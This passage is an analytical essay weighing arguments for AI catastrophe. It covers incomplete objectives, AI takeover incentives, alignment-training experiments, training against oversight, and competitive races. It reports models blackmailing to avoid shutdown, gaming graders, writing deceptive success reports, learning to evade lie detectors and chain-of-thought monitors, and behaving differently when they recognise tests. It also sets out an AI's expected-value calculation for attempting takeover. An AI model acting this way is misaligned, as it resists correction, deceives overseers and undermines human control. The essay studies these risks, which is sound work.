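Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of an AI's objective is fatal. In their model, a person cares about several goods and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one good eventually means less of another. The robot keeps increasing its score on that objective for as long as it can.

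In a version with two goods, a video site has 100 places on its home page and fills 20 with adverts and 80 with posts from the user's friends. The company needs both, because it has no income without adverts and no users without posts. Let the value of the page be the number of adverts times the number of posts. The company then tells a program to maximize adverts. The last column shows what would happen if the company would accept either good in place of the other.

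| Adverts | Posts | Value if the company needs both (adverts × posts) | Value if either will do (adverts + posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At first the program does just what the company hoped. Past the halfway point it does harm, but nothing in its objective makes it stop, so it continues until it has replaced the last post.

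Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this draining is general. If the robot settles into a final state, every good missing from its objective will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could trade some of it for a higher score. But draining a good is not always a disaster, as the last column shows. Their main theorem is that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any standard you set. This holds when goods have diminishing returns, for example, but fails when the company will swap adverts for posts one for one. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. Posts can't fall below zero, so the value of the page can't either. If the program could also fill the page with abuse, the page's value could fall much further.

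They also simulated a recommendation system with four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The objective included only two of these, and whichever two they chose, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

Omitting a good is fatal in this example, which is good support for Yudkowsky's claim about omissions. But the example also supports Grace, because misjudging a good's importance isn't fatal. Suppose the program's objective includes both goods but gives posts slightly too much weight, so that it maximizes adverts × posts^1.1. It will choose about 48 adverts and 52 posts, and the page will keep 99.8% of its best possible value. If the program gives posts twice the proper weight, the page still keeps 89%.

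Updating the objective also makes a big difference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain steadily by telling the robot, at regular intervals, to work on whichever goods matter most then. The company only has to notice that it is now short of posts, which doesn't require a complete theory of what it wants. If the program changes one place a day and the company checks every ten days, the program can overshoot the best mix by at most ten places, which leaves 60 adverts, 40 posts and a value of 2,400. If the program can replace all 80 posts overnight, the first check comes too late to prevent the loss.

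For the guarantee to hold, the robot must not waste resources, must not change the world faster than people can react, and must not stop them from changing its objective. A gradual takeoff therefore makes an incomplete objective much less dangerous in this model, unless the AI resists correction. (The robot could also leave every unmentioned good alone. On a full home page this would leave the program with nothing to do, since every new advert displaces a post.)

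### When the AI gets better at pursuing its objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that an AI with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, regardless of how the AI achieves them, tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough.

Their example is a program that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A very capable program therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so the tests still pass, which could lead to an enormous blackout. A program that acted at random would be harmless, because it wouldn't be competent enough to get a change to the software accepted.

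Once the engineers spot a trick like this, they can change the objective to forbid it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many tricks to forbid in advance. Their theorem sets a minimum for how much information about human preferences a safe objective has to contain. Roughly,

information needed ≥ information needed to identify one safe outcome ÷ chance that a given outcome is achievable

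The division is needed because the AI may be unable to bring about a given safe outcome, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs about a million of them. Describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes of data, and describing a million would be infeasible.

The theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good tells the AI nothing about any other. Human values aren't like that, because if you know that somebody would hate a blackout in Boston, you can guess how they'd feel about one in Chicago. The paper also considers groups of similar outcomes that are all equally good, and argues that the designer would still need just as many alternatives. This further assumes that if one outcome in a group is out of reach, so are all the others. But it is much easier to keep a power grid running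 somehow than to bring about one exact sequence of events on it. The theorem therefore shows how bad things would be if the value of each outcome had to be learned separately, but it doesn't show that human values meet that condition.

Marklund and colleagues also prove, without assuming that values are so disconnected, that an imperfect objective can do better than no AI at all, provided that something limits how hard the AI pursues it. This suggests that the tolerance for error shrinks as AI gets better at finding extreme ways to raise its score. A company whose objective is off by the same amount every year could therefore go from safe to unsafe. This could happen as easily in a gradual takeoff as in a fast one, but a gradual takeoff would give the company more opportunities to update the objective, and the theorem applies only to objectives that stay fixed.

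### Whether an AI with the wrong goals would seek power

Value fragility concerns what an AI would do with the world after taking it over. Carlsmith points out that whether it would try to take over is a different question. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and a future run by humans at some number in between. If it cares about nothing else, trying is worthwhile when

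chance of success > value of the human-run future ÷ 100

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values the human-run future at 99, it needs a better than 99% chance of success to prefer attempting a takeover, but if it values that future at 10, it needs only a better than 10% chance. If value is fragile, meaning that small differences in values lead to very different ideal worlds, then the AI may think as little of our ideal world as we think of its.

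For an AI so powerful that a takeover is certain to succeed, even a 1% improvement is worth having. A gradual takeoff should include a long period when success is far from certain, and the AI's choice during that period depends heavily on how much it dislikes a future with humans in charge. The formula leaves out any dislike the AI has of lying and killing, which would also affect its choice. Carlsmith suggests that people could reduce the AI's incentive to take over by making credible promises to share power.

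People usually expect AI to seek power because of the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Two AIs can also come into conflict even if their goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

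The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest figure in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers, grants in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that power would help with many goals. But Thorstad argues that it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue power, let alone pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if able to get away with it.

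Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a superintelligence moves resources between regions of the universe and will readily drain any region it doesn't care about. Thorstad objects that this result depends on the trade-offs the model assumes, and is little evidence about whether power is useful for many goals. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues takes any desirable reward function and rearranges it into many undesirable ones. This treats developers as if they chose rewards without judgment. The theorem also shows at most that AI systems would keep their options open and avoid being shut down, which is far short of conquering the world.

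Thorstad also complains that the AI in these models is wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. Language models can already reproduce many human moral judgments. But an AI could understand morality without caring about it, just as a good con artist understands honesty, and Thorstad acknowledges this distinction.

Some AI systems with the wrong goals might not seek power. Grace points out that a chess player who cares only about winning the current game won't gather resources for future games. Companies rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to train AI to do so. Grace also imagines a program that behaves like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable. It makes plans and studies the competition, but it doesn't try to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour.

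Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish a catastrophe. But Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because other values outweigh the money. An AI would need similar values to restrain it, and whether it has them depends on how well training works.

### Experiments on how well training works

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the AI learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and some models resorted to blackmail. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The table gives training text in tokens, chunks of text about the length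 of a short word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the tests, had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also explained why the behaviour was right worked much better. The advice examples did just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user, not Claude, faced the dilemma in them. Their quality was crucial. Misbehaviour went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude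 should behave.

Training can therefore carry over to situations that look quite different. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Some of this improvement lasted through later training aimed at harmlessness.

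The same work also found that training on examples that closely resembled the tests improved the model's test scores but not its behaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such examples, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. Yet in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the tests would have greatly underestimated how far the model was from behaving as intended.

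OpenAI had less success training on documents. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on stories and articles about misaligned AI made it behave worse in similar situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI calls these early negative results. The effect lasted in Anthropic's case and faded in OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's later training was about harmlessness and OpenAI's was about reasoning, but the models and documents also differed.

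Bad behaviour has spread further in other experiments. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began giving malicious advice and declaring that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the effect apparently depended on the deception and not on the insecure code alone.

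*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical alignment training, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. This gives developers a way to influence how alignment training generalizes, but it also means that good examples alone don't determine which values a model learns.

People at Anthropic interpret their own evidence differently. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow settings. By then Claude and other systems had carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger says that most current models are pretty well aligned, though he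 is still very worried about future ones. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average human would want. If that is right, at least one model is already within the human range that Grace describes.

How hard alignment is depends largely on whether developers can measure the problem they are trying to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public tests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how AI systems doing work that is harder to check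 sometimes cheat and then write reports that convince a reviewer they have succeeded. Occasionally this worked even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating.

All these experiments tested current models, which aren't capable enough to take over. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models improve, and that the methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The 4.7-fold increase in size is encouraging, but it is still far from superintelligence.

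The percentages also don't directly measure how far a model's values are from the intended ones. A model that misbehaves in 1% of tests might have good values and occasionally slip, or bad values that rarely show. Even occasional slips would matter if one were enough to cause a catastrophe, which depends on what the AI can do and whether people can undo it. If each opportunity carries an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 70 opportunities, and a widely used AI would have far more than that.

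The evidence doesn't justify near-certainty that alignment is impossibly hard, and it gives even less reason to be nearly certain that it's easy. Developers can greatly reduce the problems they know how to measure, and the improvement sometimes carries over to other problems, but they can't yet predict when it will.

### If alignment is easy

For the deletion test, suppose first that developers can easily and reliably keep the error in an AI's values within the tolerance, however small the tolerance is. Values may still be as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, but that would make no difference, because developers could avoid the errors that would be fatal.

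The versions of the argument that need misaligned AI then fail, including Carlsmith's version and Christiano's second route. Someone might still build a misaligned system out of carelessness or malice, but well-behaved AI could help stop it.

The future could still go badly through misuse, as in Nielsen's argument, or because institutions hand over control to AI systems that are only following instructions. As a rough guide, removing the 20% chance that AI wants to eliminate humanity from Alexander's estimates lowers the total risk from 44% to at most 30%. The total would be somewhat lower still, because the 30% includes partly misaligned AI. That is easily enough risk for a sensible government to plan for, but most of it would not come from AI turning against people.

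### If near misses are tolerable

Now suppose that alignment is as hard as before, but an AI whose values are roughly right would produce a roughly good future. This weakens the argument less, because few of the restatements rely on small errors being fatal. In his premise, Carlsmith refers to systems that seek power in unintended ways, but doesn't specify how far their values are from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that nobody chose, which would be a large error.

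How much the risk falls depends on how often developers miss narrowly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they get an AI's values almost exactly right, a 40% chance of a near miss and a 30% chance of a large one. The chance of disaster is 70% if only the first result is survivable, but 30% if near misses are survivable too. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone could give up the claim that small errors are fatal and still be very worried. To be nearly certain of disaster, that person would have to believe that large misses are almost inevitable, which the experiments so far don't support.

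Grace identifies one way an AI's values could end up far from those its developers want, even if the training data is excellent. The AI might come to understand its situation and pretend to have the desired values, while its real goals could be almost anything. More data normally narrows the gap, but it wouldn't help here, because the AI would already be giving the right answers. If this is likely, showing that values are robust to small errors is not very reassuring.

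Near misses could also add up in a gradual takeoff, because each generation of AI may help train the next. Suppose the tolerance is 10 units from the original goal and each generation drifts by 2. If every drift is in the same direction, the sixth generation will be outside the tolerance. If the directions are random, the errors partly cancel out, and the typical distance after ten generations is only about 6.3 (2 × √10). Developers can avoid much of this drift by comparing each new system with what people originally wanted, not just with its predecessor.

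## Testing the claim that training against oversight is dangerous

Developers mostly rely on tests to find out whether a new system will do what people wanted. They also train on the results. If a model lies in a test, they can reward it for honest answers until it no longer lies in that test. The model would then score perfectly whether the training had made it honest or had taught it to lie only in situations the test doesn't cover.

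Optimization against oversight means training or selecting systems to pass the checks that people use to oversee them. The claim is that this can remove either a fault or only its visible signs, and that more capable systems have more ways to pass the checks while still having the fault. This claim doesn't depend on takeoff speed. If it is true, it explains why years of trial and error might not make AI safe, and Christiano's second route needs such an explanation.

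### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. A common example in AI is reward hacking, also called reward gaming, where a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) consider it a classic case of Goodhart's law when a model learns to fool a lie detector instead of learning to tell the truth.

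This is different from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a health inspector misses mice on one visit in ten, by chance. Three visits will all miss them only once in a thousand times, so more inspections solve the problem. Now suppose the city closes every restaurant that fails, and inspectors never look in the cellar. After some years, the surviving restaurants will tend to have spotless kitchens and neglected cellars, even if no owner planned it. Inspectors could find the problem by visiting the cellar, but not by visiting the kitchen more often. An owner who recognizes the inspector's car is harder to catch, because that owner can clean whichever room the inspector is about to enter.

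An AI system that models its overseer can behave well in a test it has never met before, as long as it can tell that it is being tested. Training could leave even a very simple system behaving badly where the overseer doesn't check, but only a fairly capable system could recognize a test. This is the best reason to think that the danger grows as AI improves.

### A hundred candidate systems

Suppose a company has 100 candidate systems. Ninety are sound, eight have a fault that the company's check catches, and two have a fault that the check misses. The company can discard the eight that fail, or train them on the check until they pass. Suppose the training repairs six and conceals the fault in the other two.

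| | Sound | Visibly faulty | Faulty but hidden | Hidden faults as a share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 8 | 2 | 2.0% |
| After discarding | 90 | 0 | 2 | 2.2% |
| After training on the check | 96 | 0 | 4 | 4.0% |

Both methods reduce the number of faulty systems, from ten to two or to four. Discarding is safer here, but only because training concealed a quarter of the visible faults. If training conceals a fraction c of them, the share of hidden faults afterwards is

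(2 + 8c) ÷ 100

This equals the 2.2% from discarding when c is 1/46, or about 2%. Training on the check is safer than discarding as long as the rate of concealment is below that. The company can't use the check to find out whether the rate is above or below 2%, because every remaining system passes in both cases.

The break-even point is correct only if training doesn't change the two hidden faults. But what a system learns sometimes carries over to situations outside its training, so training might repair one of the hidden faults too. If it did, and concealed only one of the eight visible faults, two hidden faults would remain in 100 systems, which is slightly better than discarding.

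A gradual takeoff gives this process longer to run. Suppose developers find eight new faults in each generation of AI, training repairs six and hides the other two, and the next generation inherits the hidden ones. After ten generations, training will have repaired 60 faults and hidden 20. Developers will also have had years to invent better checks, which might uncover many of the 20. More time therefore helps only if the checks improve faster than training weakens them.

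### Measuring the rate of concealment

Researchers can measure how often training conceals a fault when they can check the truth independently. Cundy and Gleave built 65,000 examples in which an AI assistant has the facts and can either answer a question truthfully or lie. In one, a chief financial officer asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the assistant's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

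They then trained language models using a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth scored 1, and a detected lie scored −1. This scoring imitates human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it. The trained model lied in only 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, but in 93% when the detector caught 57%.

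A little arithmetic shows that this was more than ordinary measurement error. If the detector catches a share p of lies, and a model lies without regard to the detector, its average score is

2 × (1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

With a detector that catches 57% of lies, a lie scores 0.29 on average, well below the 1 point for telling the truth, so a model that lied at random would have scored higher by being honest. The trained model lied anyway, because training had taught it to tell lies that the detector tended to miss. The detector's 57% success rate on ordinary lies did not predict how well it would catch those.

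The result also depended on how the model was trained. The 93% came from a method in which the model tries out its own answers and learns from their scores. A method that learns from fixed pairs of answers, and so explores less, produced lies in 15% of answers with a detector that caught 82% of lies. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also kept the rate of lying low, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. So training on a check doesn't always teach concealment, and developers have some control over whether it does.

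The experiment offers less support for the idea that the danger grows with capability. Cundy and Gleave compared models of three sizes and found no clear trend, though even the largest was small by current standards. They expect larger models to need fewer examples of undetected lies before learning to produce them, but lie detectors also work better on larger models.

Outside the laboratory, developers seldom know how much a check misses. The essay *calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends heavily on the check's sensitivity, the share of faults it catches. Suppose 3 systems in 100 fail and the check never raises a false alarm. At 60% sensitivity, about five systems are faulty and two of them have passed, while at 99%, almost no faulty system has passed. Researchers can estimate sensitivity by planting faults in a model and seeing how many the check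 finds. But they would have to estimate it again after training on the check, because training could change it, as in the example of the hundred systems, where it falls from 80% to zero.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. His main reason for the warning, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent broke the rules to complete its task and then deceived the people who got in its way.

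Christiano defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems are in control and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance of a takeover within three years at about 50% if development goes as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone looks closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down.

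The statement still needs several premises besides the one about scores. An AI that games a programming test has, at most, the goal of passing it. For a takeover to happen, training must produce systems that pursue power more widely, people must miss the signs or fail to act on them, and the systems must become strong enough to win within three years.

Christiano linked gaming to power-seeking in a statement he published in September when he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the statement in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). He argues that training by reward could lead AI agents to undermine human control, gather resources and hide what they have done, and that recent incidents show this is more than a theoretical possibility. The incidents show agents deceiving people to finish a task, but they are weaker evidence that an agent would seek power once the task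 was over.

The premise about strength reintroduces fast takeoff. In the September statement, Christiano also attributes the size of the current risk to AI's growing skill at AI research, which could set off a rapid intelligence explosion. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a later lecture in which Christiano sketched a fast takeoff, with AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. In 2019 he had described failures that could build up over many years, but the three-year warning is a different argument, and a gradual takeoff would remove the basis for its date.

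He gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and he puts the risk of a takeover in that year, at full speed, well above 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built under those conditions would take over more than 30% of the time, which gives a rough estimate of how much the other premises contribute. He hasn't said what that figure would be if the same systems arrived after ten years of gradual progress.

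Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, objects that such a warning makes little sense from Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. This criticizes his conduct, and all the premises could be true even if the criticism is fair.

### Reward gaming and test recognition in current models

Reward gaming is common, and it isn't always an honest mistake. The research organization METR has recorded agents cheating on programming tasks. According to *misalignment classifiers*, an essay on detecting such behaviour, these agents could report afterwards that they had violated the specification, but they did it anyway.

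Some kinds of gaming have become much rarer. In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a model is asked to summarize a coding session that went badly. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, the rate of dishonest summaries was 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. The test compares the model's account with what really happened, so if training mostly concealed faults, one might expect a smaller improvement.

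Less reassuringly, the same card reports that in coding exercises where cheating the grader was a particular risk, about 24% of training episodes showed signs that the model was aware of the grading without mentioning it. Being aware of a test isn't misbehaviour, but a system has to recognize tests before it can behave differently in them.

Some evidence suggests that a newer model does behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark of opportunities to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, versus about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. peralice then added a line to one of the exercises where Fable 5.2 still cheated, stating that the exercise measured how agents behave.

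| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Fable 5.1, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on an explicit announcement. Adding the line removed about four fifths of Fable 5.2's remaining cheating but made hardly any difference to Fable 5.1. The line might also have worked as an instruction, by making it clear that the user cared about conduct and not just the score. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, and peralice's impression is that it exaggerates its results about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

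Anthropic's audits of its latest models support the same conclusion. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how this awareness changed the models' behaviour. The audits would be too optimistic if a model behaved better than usual when it suspected a test, but not if it behaved more recklessly because it thought nothing was at stake.

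In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that training can conceal faults as well as repair them. It doesn't show that concealment is the usual result, and nobody has published how often it happens in a leading model.

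### Checks kept out of training

The obvious remedy is to keep some checks that developers never train on. *The Most Forbidden Technique* says developers should train on what the AI produces, but never on the tools they use to find out how it produced it. The most important of these tools now is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Cundy and Gleave recount that in 2025 OpenAI researchers penalized a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, now recommends that developers avoid training this reasoning to look nice. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions anyway.

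A numerical example in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows how much it can help to keep a test out of training. Suppose only 10% of a company's ideas for training AI produce an aligned system. The company has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, but misaligned systems can easily learn to pass it. If the company trains on the test, nearly every system will pass, and a passing system is still only about 10% likely to be aligned. If it instead uses the test only after training, discarding any system that fails and trying another idea, nine aligned and nine misaligned systems will pass out of every 100 attempts, so a passing system is 50% likely to be aligned.

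That is a fivefold improvement, but a chance of about 50% is still too low to justify deploying a superintelligence. The result also depends on having a good test and methods that produce aligned systems often enough. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned system, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance rises only to about 2%.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a check can be the better choice even if it ruins the check. It uses Bayes' rule:

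odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (chance that an aligned system passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one passes)

Training on the check lowers the ratio in brackets but may raise the odds before the check. In the example, if training on the test made the test worthless but also made 60% of the systems aligned, the company would be better off than with the 50% it gets from keeping the test separate. Keeping the test separate is also expensive, because only 18% of attempts pass and the company needs between five and six attempts on average. At the reply's figure of $10 billion for a large training run, those attempts would cost about $56 billion.

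The reply is right that neither policy is always best. But a company that trains on its only good check can no longer tell whether the training worked. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes a sensible compromise: train on some checks and keep others whose failures are uncorrelated with them. It is hard to find out whether the failures are uncorrelated, because two checks may miss the same problems, or training on one may make both unreliable.

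Keeping a check separate from training is also hard. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model only on its final answers can still make its reasoning look safer than it is, because the habit of producing safe-looking answers can spread to the reasoning. The researchers also found two ways to reduce the effect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time.

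A check that isn't used in training can still affect which systems are kept, because developers use it to choose between them. Suppose the company with the hundred systems compares two training recipes. Recipe A repairs six of the eight visible faults and leaves the other two visible. Recipe B repairs four and conceals four. On the separate check, A has two failures and B has none, so a company that picks the best score will pick B and end up with six hidden faults. If it had picked A, it could have discarded the two systems that failed and kept 98 systems with only two hidden faults.

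Using a check to choose among training recipes exerts much weaker pressure than training against it. Picking the best of 32 recipes is like halving the options five times, while training adjusts billions of numbers over thousands of steps. It would take some bad luck for one of a few dozen recipes to hide faults from a check that nobody trained on. The exception is a system that recognizes tests in general, because it could pass even a check it had never been trained on, and nearly any recipe that produced such a system would score well. Separate checks are therefore good at catching faults that the training check doesn't cover, but poor at catching a system that can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly bases its case that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely on the company's alignment assessment, and it lists among its limitations that models may recognize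 evaluations more often than the company believes.

### If training never favours concealment

For the deletion test, suppose that whenever training stops a system from failing a check, it does so by removing the fault. Training on the check would then leave two hidden faults in 100 systems, a better result than discarding the systems that fail, and developers could safely train on every check. Faults that no check catches would remain, but each new check would be a permanent gain.

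Christiano's second route is weakened the most, because it can no longer rely on training to favour systems that seem nice over systems that are nice. Influence-seeking systems might still appear by accident, but trying harder to get rid of them would no longer make them more common. Carlsmith's version is also weaker, because fixing the symptoms would also fix the cause. Christiano's warning at the Hinton Lectures would have to rely on faults that no check catches, or on companies going ahead with systems whose faults they can see.

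Yudkowsky and Soares could keep more of their argument. A system might honestly pass every test and still go wrong when it first has real power, just as Bob might be a decent mock dictator, with no secret plans, and still become a bad real one. But they would find it harder to defend their near-certainty of catastrophe, because gradual progress would give developers many chances to make real repairs before then. Christiano's first route is almost unaffected, because it depends on people being unable to measure what they want and doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Nielsen's argument and *Gradual Disempowerment* are unaffected.

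The premise isn't sufficient for catastrophe either, because training can conceal a fault only if there is one. If all 100 systems were sound to begin with, any amount of training on the check would do no harm. In the worst case for the original hundred, training conceals all eight faults the check could detect, so the company still has ten faulty systems but the check no longer finds any of them.

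## Testing the claim that competition forces unsafe deployment

A company that suspects its best system has a hidden fault could delay the release for a year and build better checks. According to the claim about competitive pressure, the company won't wait because its rivals won't.

The weak form of the claim is that competition makes developers skip precautions they know how to take, so a solvable problem goes unsolved. Misaligned AI still causes the damage, and competition explains why somebody deployed it. The strong form is that competition displaces people even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

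### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the weak form as a game in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

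A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose µ and e both equal 1, and two teams, neither knowing its own ability or its rival's, start with precautions of 0.9. If one team cuts its precautions to 0.89, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 to the team and losing is worth nothing, so the cut gains it 0.009. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. The team gains overall, and its rival has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where another cut of the same size would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005.

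The chance of disaster is now 50%, although both teams understood the risk exactly and could have made it zero. The teams have also cut their own chances of building a successful AI from 50% to 25% each.

For n teams that don't know anyone's ability, the general result is

chance of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least as large as e × n.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of ability (µ) | Chance of disaster |
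|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

In the last row, differences in ability matter so much that skimping on precautions hardly helps a team win. More surprisingly, information about ability makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own ability or both teams' abilities. A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a rival close behind.

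These results rely on a large prize for coming first, which resembles the decisive advantage in Bostrom's argument. Removing fast takeoff doesn't necessarily make the race safer, because the danger depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). After a gradual takeoff, second place might be worth nearly as much as first, which would lower e, but a gradual takeoff also gives more teams time to catch up, which would raise n. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1.

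The model also assumes that every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be useful in the real world. This is true of many precautions, since customers won't pay for a program that deletes their files. It is less true of precautions against a system that behaves well until it can take over, because customers would buy that system even without them.

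### How people could lose control of AI that obeys them

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues for the strong form. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, both because people vote and choose what to buy and because these systems can't run without people. The paper asks what happens when AI can do the work instead.

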